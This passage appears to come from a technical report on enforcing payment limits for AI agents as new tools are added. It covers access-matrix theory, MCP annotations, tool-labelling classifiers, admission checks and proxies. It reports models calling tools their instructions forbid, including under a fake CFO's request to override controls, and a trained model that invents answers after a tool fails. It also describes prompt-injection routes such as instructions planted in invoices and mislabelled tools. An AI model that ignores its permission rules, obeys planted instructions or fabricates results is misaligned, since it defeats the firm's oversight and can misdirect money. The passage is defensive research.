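Ideally, a firm would have a program that checks its rules and tools to see whether any sequence of actions can break a rule. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can do this for every system.

Their model is a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (an active party such as a program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a short sequence of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands contain no loops and can't test whether a right is absent.

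Rule 2 fits this model with a small adjustment. The agent starts with the rights "edit" and "pay" for a supplier, and the command for update_payee_account deletes "pay" when the agent edits the record. The rule holds as long as no later command restores "pay". If a new tool for re-approving suppliers restores it, the agent can change the details, re-approve the supplier and pay.

Harrison and colleagues call a system unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that didn't contain it. Users sometimes grant rights on purpose, so an analyst first removes the trusted subjects and then asks what the others could do.

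The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical device that can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and the subject's rights record the symbol on it. Another right marks the machine's position and state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. A chosen right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which Alan Turing's work had shown to be impossible.

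Restricted systems are easier.

| System | Can a program always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Any commands of the permitted form | No |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case |
| Each command consists of a single step | Yes, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no fast method is known |
| The particular system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

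The last entry comes from *Foundational Results*, a chapter on this work in the textbook *Computer Security*. Harrison and colleagues warned against reading too much into either kind of result, because engineers can still prove that a particular system is safe, and the single-step case is too simple to describe realistic systems.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in the proof for single-step commands, which wrongly assumed that an analyst can ignore deletions. They repaired that proof, and the main result stands. They also argued for a different definition, under which a right leaks only if it reaches a cell that lacked it at the start. Safety is undecidable under both definitions, but the difference matters for Rule 2. The agent had the right to pay at the start, lost it and then regained it, which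 counts as a leak under the 1976 definition but not under the newer one.

The 1976 analysis assumes a fixed set of commands, so the theorem doesn't address the addition of new tools. Each new tool adds one or more commands, so an earlier proof that the company's system was safe no longer applies. Even if all the company's old tools belonged to an easy case, run_batch_file might not, because it carries out many steps in one call and might create new payees.

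Zhu and Wang restrict the problem so that a program can decide it. Their checker uses a finite list of approved effects, resources and conditions, and it blocks any action it can't decide on. In 48 cases where an agent's plan had drifted from its task, the checker let through no forbidden result, and it let the agent finish all 48 matching harmless cases. A simpler checker that checked only the sequence of actions let every operation through in 11 of the drifted cases. Those violations depended on details outside the sequence, such as which resource an action touched or whether the information behind it was out of date. These results come from a domain that the researchers had described completely, which a firm can't do for a tool it hasn't seen.

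### The containment condition

A correct rule can still fail if part of it is lost before it reaches the enforcement point. Suppose the company records Rule 1 correctly, but its software turns the rule into a token with a general "payments" scope and no limit. The payment server checks that the token is genuine and sends £400,000, with every component working as designed.

Zhou and Zhang state a condition that excludes such failures. Everything that the working controls allow, described in the terms of the approved policy, must be something the policy permits. In symbols,

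α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. ℰ(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The mapping α converts each effect into the policy's vocabulary, so a request to the bank becomes "a payment of £400,000 to this payee". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits, and ⊆ means that every member of the first set is also in the second. The £400,000 payment is in the first set but not the second, so the condition fails. For a daily cap or Rule 2, the sets contain whole histories of actions.

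The condition goes in one direction only. Controls that block some permitted payments still satisfy it, at the cost of useful work.

A program can check the condition if three requirements hold. The policy and the descriptions of effects must use a formal language simple enough for the problem to be decidable. The mapping α must include every resource that a call might touch, although it may also include others. Every action a tool takes must pass through the controls.

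The company can use the condition for schedule_payment only if it knows what the tool can do. Zhou and Zhang propose describing this in an effect contract, a more detailed form of effect label. The contract lists the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make in other systems. The enforcement point compares the contract with the policy before it allows a call.

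If the contract for schedule_payment lists an effect that the tool can't produce, the check may refuse harmless payments, and somebody will probably complain. But the check may approve a forbidden action without anyone noticing if the contract omits an effect. Suppose the contract states only that the tool registers payments to approved payees, but the tool also adds unknown payees to the approved list. The check passes because the declared effects comply with the policy, even though the real effects violate it. A complete contract becomes wrong in the same way when the tool gains an effect but keeps its name.

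Zhou and Zhang suggest compiling contracts from analysis of the program's code, records of what it did, its developers' descriptions, and trial runs in an isolated copy. They would mark effects that remain uncertain and compare contracts between versions. They present this as a research direction and report no test of it. A firm that can't inspect a remote service has to rely largely on the supplier's description and on observed behaviour, which may not reveal a rare effect.

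### Two rules for changing permissions

Progent lets permissions change during a task but treats reductions and additions differently. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that can settle logical statements about numbers and text, checks whether a rule change would permit any new calls, across all possible arguments. The change needs approval unless the solver shows that it wouldn't. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink but can't grow, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

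Suppose a user asks the agent to settle one invoice, and the payment rule allows up to £5,000 to any approved payee. After the agent reads the invoice, the language model may narrow the rule to £3,200 and this supplier. That change takes effect immediately. If an instruction planted in the invoice leads the model to permit schedule_payment as well, the solver detects that the change expands the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse it.

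Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which includes banking tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents completed about as many of their tasks as they did without Progent. Most of the improvement came from the first set of rules, which alone cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. None of it came from refusing expansions, because the system approved every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the AgentDojo figure was zero. Only 6% of changes to the rules were expansions.

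Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, which is a weakness of rules tied to names. Progent's guarantee also covers only calls, not their effects. If send_payment changes its behavior but keeps its name, the same calls are permitted, but their possible effects may grow. The rule language also can't express a daily total, because each condition refers to the arguments of a single call.

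Zhang and Zhang instead set a ceiling on effects when the user grants permission. The ceiling B is a fixed set of effects, such as payments from one account of up to £5,000 to approved payees, and a budget for the day can accompany it. At any time t, the system may propose some active authority for the agent, and the monitor, their enforcement point, keeps only the part that lies under the ceiling:

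Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B.

The active authority Pₜ may shrink freely. It may grow given certain evidence, such as a record of payments without errors, but only the user can raise B, by granting a new permission. Evidence can't raise B because the agent produces much of it itself, and because a good record with send_payment doesn't show that schedule_payment is safe.

Each grant also lists the kinds of change under which it stays valid. If the company's grant covers new tools on approved servers, the agent may receive authority to use schedule_payment within the ceiling. If it doesn't, the monitor suspends the grant when the tool appears, even though the payments would have stayed under £5,000. The company can use the list to decide whether to keep trusting an agent that has changed, separately from how much money is at risk.

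Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent can't take its effects beyond the ceiling, B. They show that an action's real effects lie within the effects that the monitor has verified for the request, which lie within the active authority, which lies within B. The proof assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that any agent it delegates to receives no more authority than it has.

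The first link is the weakest for a new tool. The monitor must know everything that a call to schedule_payment might do, which is what an effect contract is supposed to provide. If a hidden change lets the tool do more, that link fails and the ceiling no longer guarantees anything. Progent's fixed general rules, which override the rules written for each task, are a partial equivalent, but they too refer to tool names and arguments.

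### Browsers and code runners

Even an accurate and complete contract would be of little use for tools such as browsers and code runners. They have hardly any fixed function, so their label would be close to "may do anything". Blocking every tool with this label would stop the agent from browsing at all, while permitting them would allow almost any effect.

Reading a program before it runs can't always show whether it is safe. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider an agent that can send any program to a computer. They call the agent unsafe if it ever requests a program that behaves exactly like some known dangerous one. Their central example is an agent that runs program p and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. This agent is unsafe exactly when p finishes, and no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program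 will finish. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered, but finding the answer can still take impractically long.

This result has the same limits as the one from 1976. It rules out a perfect method for all agents and programs, but a firm can still verify a short program or restrict the language in which the agent writes. It also defines danger by a program's complete behaviour, whereas the company is concerned only with whether money leaves its account in breach of the rules. A check at the account can refuse a £400,000 payment because it exceeds the £5,000 limit, without having to predict what the program will do.

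Rules for general-purpose tools therefore have to be enforced at the resource the tools act on. Market-access controls, which check brokers' orders before they reach an exchange, are an established financial example. For agents, Zhou and Zhang's survey includes systems that intercept a browser's web requests, confine the process in which a tool server runs, or identify the exact object that an operation will reach. The company could keep the bank credential in a payment gateway that applies all three rules, and give the browser and the code runner no credential that can move money. If the company later opens a second bank account, the agent can't use it until somebody connects it to the gateway, so default deny now applies to accounts, which are far fewer than tools.

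The gateway has to interpret the requests it receives, because a purchase on a website may consist of several web requests, and a check that recognizes only the usual form will miss a purchase made another way. Disclosure is harder to control than payment, because a code runner with network access can send invoice data to any address in any encoding. To control disclosure, the company has to restrict which data the code runner can read and which addresses it can contact.

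## Experiments on labelling new tools so that old rules apply

Suppose the company applies its limits to any tool that moves money, whatever the tool's name. The limits then cover schedule_payment only if it is labelled "moves money" before the agent calls it. The tool's supplier can attach the label, a reviewer at the company can choose one after examining the tool, or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) can assign one from the tool's description. Any of them can make a mistake, and if a payment tool lacks the label, none of the company's three rules apply to it.

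### Labels from the tool's provider

Under MCP, a server can annotate each tool with four yes-or-no hints, none of which indicates whether the tool moves money. The readOnlyHint means the tool changes nothing, and the destructiveHint means it may delete or overwrite something. The idempotentHint means repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, and the openWorldHint means the tool deals with outside systems.

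The destructive hint fits payments poorly. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a developer could honestly mark schedule_payment as non-destructive because it only adds an entry to a list of payments. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of the source code of MCP servers and hosts, counts any tool that pays or transfers money as destructive, so another developer could just as reasonably give schedule_payment the opposite hint. Developers have proposed finer annotations. One suggestion, quoted in the Model Context Protocol post on annotations, is to mark tools that read private data, are exposed to untrusted content or can send data out, so that a host can prevent all three from occurring in one session. Those labels would help against data theft but wouldn't identify a payment.

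If a server omits the hints, the protocol treats the tool by default as able to change and destroy things. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's programming agent Codex CLI, Codex may approve a call to a read-only tool automatically, but it always asks the user about a tool with the destructive hint. Other software ignores the hints, including two kits for building agents, LangChain's MCP adapters and mcp-use, according to *When Neither Side Confirms*.

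The specification requires hosts to distrust annotations from untrusted servers because the server's developer writes them and nobody has to check them. An attacker can mark a harmful tool as read-only to avoid a confirmation prompt. An honest developer can also forget to update an annotation when a tool gains a new function.

Many tools have no useful hints. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, or 18%. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry in July 2026. Of these, 65.8% had the destructive hint, but most of those were also marked read-only, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful destructive hint, and 3.1% were marked as destructive. One publisher supplied a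 large part of the sample, so these percentages partly reflect how it labels its tools.

The census researchers didn't call any of the tools, so they can't say how many hints were false. A tool's written description can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers claim only functions they have implemented, and that they disclose auxiliary functions, any data the tool sends to outsiders and any changes it makes. The company would need to know all of this to label a tool. The study also advises hosts to vet tools, for example with consistency checks, before making them available to the model. A classifier or reviewer that reads only the description will repeat the developer's omissions.

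### SEAgent's five labels

If the provider's hints are missing or too coarse, the company can use its own labels. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, an attribute-based access control system that gives every tool five labels, three describing the operation and two describing the result the tool returns. The last column applies SEAgent's criteria to update_payee_account.

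| Attribute | Values | Label for update_payee_account |
|---|---|---|
| Object | LOCAL: the machine the tool runs on. EXTERNAL: an outside service. PHYSICAL: a device, such as a door lock | EXTERNAL, if the accounting system is a separate service |
| Action | READ: retrieves information without changing anything. WRITE: changes or deletes stored information. EXECUTE: sets off an operation, such as an email or a payment | WRITE |
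| Sensitivity | LOW: negligible risk. MODERATE: may affect the system or the user's status, but causes no direct harm. HIGH: may cause irreversible harm, financial loss or physical danger | HIGH, because a wrong account number can send money to a thief |
| Privacy of the result | GENERAL: public or harmless information. PERSONAL: sensitive information about a person | GENERAL, if the tool returns only a confirmation |
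| Integrity of the result | TRUSTED: filtered or verified. UNFILTERED: may contain hidden instructions or other harmful content | TRUSTED, if the confirmation is a fixed text |

The two result labels depend on details that a tool's description may leave out. If update_payee_account returns the whole updated record, and the supplier is a sole trader, the privacy label should be PERSONAL. Ji and colleagues had people and a language model label a similar tool, which updates a Facebook profile. The people's labels matched the model's on four counts but differed on privacy, where the people assigned PERSONAL and the model GENERAL.

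SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases during a task. A policy describes a path through this graph, sets conditions on the labels along it, and allows the action, denies it or asks the user. Ji and colleagues wrote four policies for their tests:

- If an external tool has returned unfiltered content, the agent may not then use a tool that writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity.
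- If a tool has returned personal data of high sensitivity, the agent may not then send an email.
- If a database has returned unfiltered content, the agent may use only tools of low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent may use only tools of low sensitivity, even when it works through another agent.

The first policy would protect the company from a forged letter announcing new bank details. The letter arrives as unfiltered content, and update_payee_account is a high-sensitivity write tool, so SEAgent refuses the call. Because the policy doesn't name the tool, it would work on the day the tool arrived, provided somebody had labelled it.

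The same policy would stop the agent from paying bills. An invoice also comes from outside the company, so read_invoice returns unfiltered content, and SEAgent would refuse the send_payment call that follows. The company could label invoices TRUSTED, but then SEAgent would also allow a payment prompted by an instruction planted in an invoice. Since SEAgent applies more specific policies first, the company could instead add a specific policy that requires a person to approve a payment after the agent reads an invoice.

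The five labels are also too broad for the company's own rules. People gave a tool for transferring bank funds the same five labels as a tool for sharing passwords. By the criteria above, update_payee_account has the same labels as a tool that deletes a software project from GitHub. A payment limit therefore needs an extra attribute with values such as "moves money" and "changes payee details".

Even with that attribute, SEAgent's policy language couldn't express all three rules. It can compare an argument with a fixed pattern, but it can't check whether two calls concern the same supplier, as Rule 2 requires, or add up the day's payments, as Rule 3 requires. SEAgent also clears its graph after each exchange with the user and restores only the parts that seem relevant to the next request, so a change to a supplier's details in the morning may be missing from the graph when the agent pays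 in the afternoon.

### SEAgent's test results

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero overall, and from 51.4% to zero on banking tasks. It also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another collection of such attacks, including those that worked through a poisoned database. Without protection, up to 80% of the InjecAgent attacks in a single category had succeeded.

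People had checked and corrected the tool labels before these tests, so the results show that the four policies work when the labels are right. The researchers also assumed that all tools came from a trusted source. SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, so it would usually allow a new tool mislabelled LOW or READ.

Ji and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, a different collection of 52 tools and 214 tasks. In a version that combined each conversation into a single request, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after a Wikipedia search, which it treats as unfiltered. They suggest labelling Wikipedia TRUSTED in practice, although anyone can edit it. When the system had to carry information between requests, the average share of correct tool calls was 68%, compared with 73% for an unprotected agent. Neither test measured how many of AgentDojo's banking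 tasks an agent can finish under the policy that would block the company's payments.

Ji and colleagues tested whether a model could do the labelling by having people and o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, label 80 tools from their descriptions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 1.00 for object, 0.92 for integrity, 0.89 for action, 0.87 for privacy and 0.77 for sensitivity. The model and the people agreed on all five labels for the two bank tools that send money.

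The disagreements about sensitivity were the most serious because most of the policies depend on it. The model usually chose the higher level, which causes unnecessary refusals but no breach. One exception was a tool that opens web pages in a browser. People labelled it EXECUTE and MODERATE because it can lead to a phishing site, while the model chose READ and LOW. With the model's labels, none of the four policies would stop an attacker from steering the browser. Ji and colleagues recommend that a model propose the labels and a person review them.

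### How often a classifier is wrong

A firm that adds tools quickly may want to skip the review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests how well a classifier labels tools without it. The classifier, Claude Sonnet 5, is part of a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and a tool server. When the proxy receives a tool list, the classifier reads each tool's name, description and input schema and assigns its labels. The proxy stores the labels and applies the user's rules each time the agent calls the tool.

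Yan's scheme suits payments better than SEAgent's because its action types include "spend". The others include read, modify, delete, send and execute, and a tool can have several. Two more labels show whether the tool handles sensitive data, such as financial or health records, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's environment. The classifier can label schedule_payment "spend", but it doesn't receive the arguments of a call, so a separate check has to compare the amount with £5,000.

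Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, favouring ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Three people labelled these independently, using the same text as the classifier, and agreed closely with one another. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the classifier's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The classifier matched the people's full set of action types for 69.0% of the tools and the main action for 90.0%. Agreement was 77.8% on data sensitivity and 86.9% on effects beyond the user's environment.

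Three simpler methods did worse than the classifier on the action types. The comparison covers all 120 tools, including the 20 that Yan used to refine the instructions, so the classifier's exact score is slightly higher here.

| Method | All action types correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Look for action words in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
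| Assign a broad scope (read, write or admin) and derive the actions from it | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copy the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The company's new tools show why keywords are weak. The word "payment" in schedule_payment indicates what the tool does, but run_batch_file contains no word about money. A search for action words would find "run" and might label the tool "execute" without adding "spend".

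The classifier wasn't always consistent either. Yan chose ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and classified each ten times. Each clear tool got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action types on different runs. As a result, a payment limit could apply to a tool on one installation of the software but not on another.

### What the errors mean for 100 new tools

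Suppose a firm adds 100 tools that are as hard to label as Yan's test tools. With 69.0% exact agreement, about 31 of them would have a missing or unnecessary action type, and about ten would have the wrong main action. Many of these errors would be harmless. Confusing "create" with "modify" makes no difference to a payment limit, but the limit would not apply to a tool that should be labelled "spend" and isn't.

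Yan estimated the dangerous errors by simulating a rule that forbids one type of action at a time. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and it wrongly stopped 4% of the others. If 20 of the firm's 100 new tools can move money, a rule against spending would miss about three of them and needlessly block about three of the other 80. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one payment tool escapes is

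1 − (1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 95%.

A single unlabelled payment tool can defeat the company's daily cap, because its payments never reach the shared counter. The payment gateway from the earlier example doesn't rely on labels, so it would still catch them.

Yan deliberately chose difficult cases, so these figures don't give the error rate for a typical tool list, which also contains many simple tools, such as a weather lookup. If one payment tool in five were as hard to label as the test tools, and the classifier labelled the rest correctly, it would miss about 3% of payment tools instead of 14%. The 14% is also an average over all action types, and payments may be easier or harder to recognize than the rest. The original collection contained many tools for developers and databases, which may differ from those a finance department uses.

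Real error rates could also be higher. Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, not ones written to mislead the classifier. The people who set the reference labels never ran the tools or read their code, so if a description didn't mention that a tool could make payments, they and the classifier could agree on the wrong label.

### Why uncertainty checks miss confident errors

Yan's proxy asks the user before it runs a tool if the classifier's confidence in a label is below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also asks if the classifier fails, returns an invalid label, or chooses a category for which the user has set no rule. If several rules apply, the proxy applies the strictest one.

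The fallback helped only a little. It reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. At the firm with 20 new payment tools, about two could still run without review. Only three of the 120 tools had confidence scores below 0.6, so nearly all the wrong labels avoided the check.

Suppose the classifier labels run_batch_file "execute" with a confidence of 0.9. The company has no reason to limit every tool that executes something, so it allows that category. The proxy then runs the file because the label is valid, the score is high and a rule allows it. It would have asked first if the confidence had been low.

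A higher threshold would send more tools to a reviewer, including many with correct labels. A firm could also run the classifier several times and refer any disagreement to a reviewer, but that wouldn't catch a tool that gets the same wrong label every time. A safer approach is to withhold a tool until a reviewer has confirmed that it can't move money or change payee details. Tools for which a missing label could cause harm are then reviewed however confident the classifier is. Asking the user for approval when the agent calls the tool is a weaker safeguard, because the user may approve a harmful action. Yan examined this risk in a separate experiment with 113 people.

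### Checking what the tool does before admitting it

A reviewer needs better evidence than the description to find an effect that the developer left out. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, describe a system that examines a tool before an agent may use it. It gathers four kinds of evidence, each more expensive than the last:

1. It reads the tool's description and documentation.
2. It records the tool's system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a network.
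3. It runs the tool in a controlled environment with imitation services and records the effects.
4. If the source code is available, it searches the code for behaviour that the trial run did not trigger.

ToolGuardian turns this evidence into a list of facts, such as "reads a database" or "changes a remote record", which can serve as effect labels. It also records mismatches between a tool's description and its observed effects. For example, suppose schedule_payment adds an unknown payee to the approved list during a trial run with an imitation bank. If the tool's description doesn't mention this, ToolGuardian can record an undeclared change. An effect contract that left out the change would also be wrong.

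Written rules then determine whether the tool is rejected, admitted with restrictions, admitted with a warning, or admitted freely. For example, a rule may reject any tool that can both run system commands and use the network.

Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on 16 MCP tools. Eight were harmless, and the other eight were real tools altered to steal data, misuse credentials or delete records while keeping their original descriptions.

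| Evidence | Harmful tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Plus system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Plus trial run | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the system rejected as many harmless tools as harmful ones. No classifier that reads only descriptions can tell a harmful copy from the original if the description is unchanged. The trial run gave the best result. Reading the source code exposed one more harmful tool, but it also revealed powerful functions in legitimate ones. The system rejected an ordinary program for controlling a computer's terminal, which can run other programs and capture the screen.

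The table counts restricted admission as a correct decision for a harmless tool, which makes the system look more convenient than it was. The system never admitted a harmless tool freely at any level of evidence. With the trial run included, it restricted all eight harmless tools, and it admitted with a restriction or a warning the two harmful tools it had missed. A firm would still have to define each restriction. For example, it could require every call to schedule_payment to pass through the payment gateway.

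Ravindran and Deochake also gave the same facts to a language model and to a program that adds up risk scores. With the trial run included, both scored 88%, the same as the written rules, so the evidence mattered more than the decision method. With descriptions alone, the model rejected no tools and warned about five harmful ones. With source code, the scoring program rejected all eight harmful tools but also five harmless ones.

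The sample is so small that one tool changes the result by six percentage points, and three of the eight harmful tools were variants of the same GitHub program. Like probing, a trial run can miss rare effects. The company may not get all four kinds of evidence for a supplier's remote server, because it can't trace system calls on a machine it doesn't control and may not receive the source code. It can still ask the supplier for a test account and try schedule_payment there.

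A correct label can become wrong when the tool changes, which is known as tool drift. SEAgent can't change its labels while the agent is running, and Yan's proxy reuses stored labels. When a tool's pinned hash changes, a firm can discard the label and examine the tool again. The hash doesn't cover the tool's code, so tools that can access money also need periodic trial runs.

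## Experiments on enforcement: instructions to the model against checks outside it

Labelling schedule_payment "moves money" doesn't block any payments by itself. The company still has to apply its payment limit to every tool with that label. It can write the limit into the model's instructions, train a model to respect it, or have a program outside the model check each call. With instructions or training, the model has to work out whether the limit applies to a new tool. An outside program allows or refuses the call regardless of what the model concludes.

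### Instructions that list the permitted tools

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often models call tools that their instructions forbid. The study used a catalogue of 507 tools based on real services, such as Stripe for payments and GitHub for software, and tagged each with a field such as payments, analytics or messaging. Each agent had permission for one field. In each of 200 tasks, a user made a request that needed a tool from another field. In one task, a user who claimed to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The model saw 71 to 182 tools at once and had to choose one.

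The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Instructions list the permitted tools and forbid the rest | A proxy removes forbidden tools from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Without guidance, the models had not been told which tools were off limits, so those figures don't measure disobedience. With the instructions, every model still broke the rule sometimes, but the type of task that caused the most trouble differed by model. Haiku did worst when users claimed higher authority, choosing a forbidden tool in 22% of those tasks. Qwen did worst when the request only implied the forbidden action, at 58%.

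The zeros follow from the design, because a model that can choose only from permitted tools can't choose a forbidden one. The experiment therefore shows how unreliable instructions are but gives little evidence of how well a proxy works in practice.

The test may also exaggerate the weakness of instructions, because the models had to call a tool. In a separate test, Uppala made tool calls optional and gave the models 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With instructions alone, Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's high rate may partly reflect a general tendency not to call tools, since it completed fewer than one in five of the legitimate tasks exactly as required.

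Uppala tested one wording of the instructions and no models from 2026, and kept the same tool catalogue throughout. If schedule_payment were added later, instructions that list the permitted tools would forbid it, much as default deny does. But the model would have to notice that the tool was missing from the list and obey. Uppala also estimates that naming the permitted tools in a catalogue of 500 would add about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) to every request.

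### The same procedure inside and outside the model

Newer models also do better with an outside check. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested GPT 5.4, a 2026 model, as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They turned each company's written policy into a workflow, a diagram of the steps the agent must complete before it changes anything. These steps may include identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting the customer's consent.

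In one version, the agent's instructions contained the workflow. In another, a second language model (the verifier) had the workflow, tracked the agent's progress and gave it the next step. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Set-up | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Workflow in the agent's instructions | 48% | 35% | 32.5% |
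| Verifier with the policy text only | 52% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Verifier with the workflow | 62% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Each domain had only 40 or 50 tasks, so small differences in score mean little. But applying the same workflow outside the agent helped much more than putting it in the agent's instructions, and in retail the longer instructions lowered the score.

These scores combine refusing forbidden requests with completing permitted ones. On the airline's forbidden requests, a simpler system that only checked calls that would change something made no errors, while the verifier with the workflow succeeded on 92%. But the simpler system finished only 19% of the permitted airline tasks, compared with 35% for the verifier. A finance department may want both a check that blocks forbidden payments and guidance that helps the agent complete permitted ones.

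The verifier can't replace the block. It removes the first unauthorized call after each user message and gives the agent feedback on what is missing. If the agent immediately repeats the call, the repeated call goes through. Kang and colleagues chose this design so that the agent could recover from mistakes, but a payment limit must block repeated calls too. They also set the workflows and tools before the tests, so the results don't show what the verifier would do with a new payment tool that the workflow doesn't include.

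### What training may not carry over

A firm could instead train a model to follow its rules without a reminder. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the related problem of how agents trained on one set of tools perform after the tools change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 6,050 examples that involved looking up places and doing calculations. One version learned by imitating correct examples (supervised fine-tuning), and another learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning).

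After training, the researchers renamed some tools, changed what others did, and reversed the required order of calls. In the test closest to a permission rule, a tool kept its familiar name but its new description forbade its use. The model trained by imitation often called the tool anyway. After 800 training steps, its accuracy was 50.4 points lower on these tasks than on the unaltered ones. The model trained with rewards made fewer such errors but also lost accuracy. Both models did very badly when the order was reversed, even though the new descriptions stated the correct order.

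Training also made the model worse at declining tasks it couldn't complete. When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, the original model declined to answer in 12.2% of cases, while the version trained by imitation declined in 0.2%. The version trained with rewards often acknowledged the failure and then invented an answer. All its training tasks had been solvable, so training never rewarded it for declining.

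Lv and colleagues then added disrupted examples to the imitation training. The loss of accuracy on forbidden descriptions shrank to 4.1 points, and the model declined 99.6% of the impossible tasks. But each kind of example mostly repaired one kind of failure, so a developer has to anticipate how the tools might change. Examples with unrecoverable errors, used alone, taught the model to decline impossible tasks, but it still lost 38.9 points of accuracy on forbidden descriptions.

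This study changed tools after training, but it measured accuracy, tool errors and refusals of impossible tasks, and the agents had no permission rules to follow. It suggests, but did not test, that a model trained to keep send_payment under £5,000 might associate the limit with that tool's name and fail to apply it to schedule_payment. Larger and newer models may adapt better.

### Filtering the list and checking the call

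Uppala's proxy applies the rules in two places. When the agent requests the tool list, the proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and returns only the tools whose tags that role permits. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the tag again. The second check is necessary because a model may call a tool that was hidden from it, either by inventing the name or by taking it from an instruction planted in a document.

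The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical list request on a single machine, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. It refused no permitted calls in the tests. However, filtering changed success rates on legitimate tasks. Llama's rose from 77.9% with instructions alone to 82.1% with filtering, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala attributes the differences to the models seeing different sets of tools.

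Uppala didn't add tools during the tests, but the design suggests that the proxy would deny untagged tools by default. A tool without a tag matches no role, so the proxy would hide it from every agent until somebody tagged it.

A tool with several tags is more dangerous, because the proxy shows it to any agent whose role permits at least one of them. If run_batch_file had the tags "reports" and "payments", an agent with permission only for reports could use it to pay suppliers. The company would need to require permission for every tag.

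The proxy also controls only which tools an agent may use. It doesn't check the arguments, so the payments role, like a broad payments scope, sets no limit on the amount. Uppala assumes that nobody has tampered with the tool catalogue, and the proxy doesn't protect against an agent delegating a task to another agent with wider permissions.

### ToolFence: limits on what a permitted tool may do

An attacker may not need a forbidden tool. If the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, a planted instruction can change only the recipient and leave the payment tool and the amount the same. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a five-step system that checks the arguments as well as the tool.

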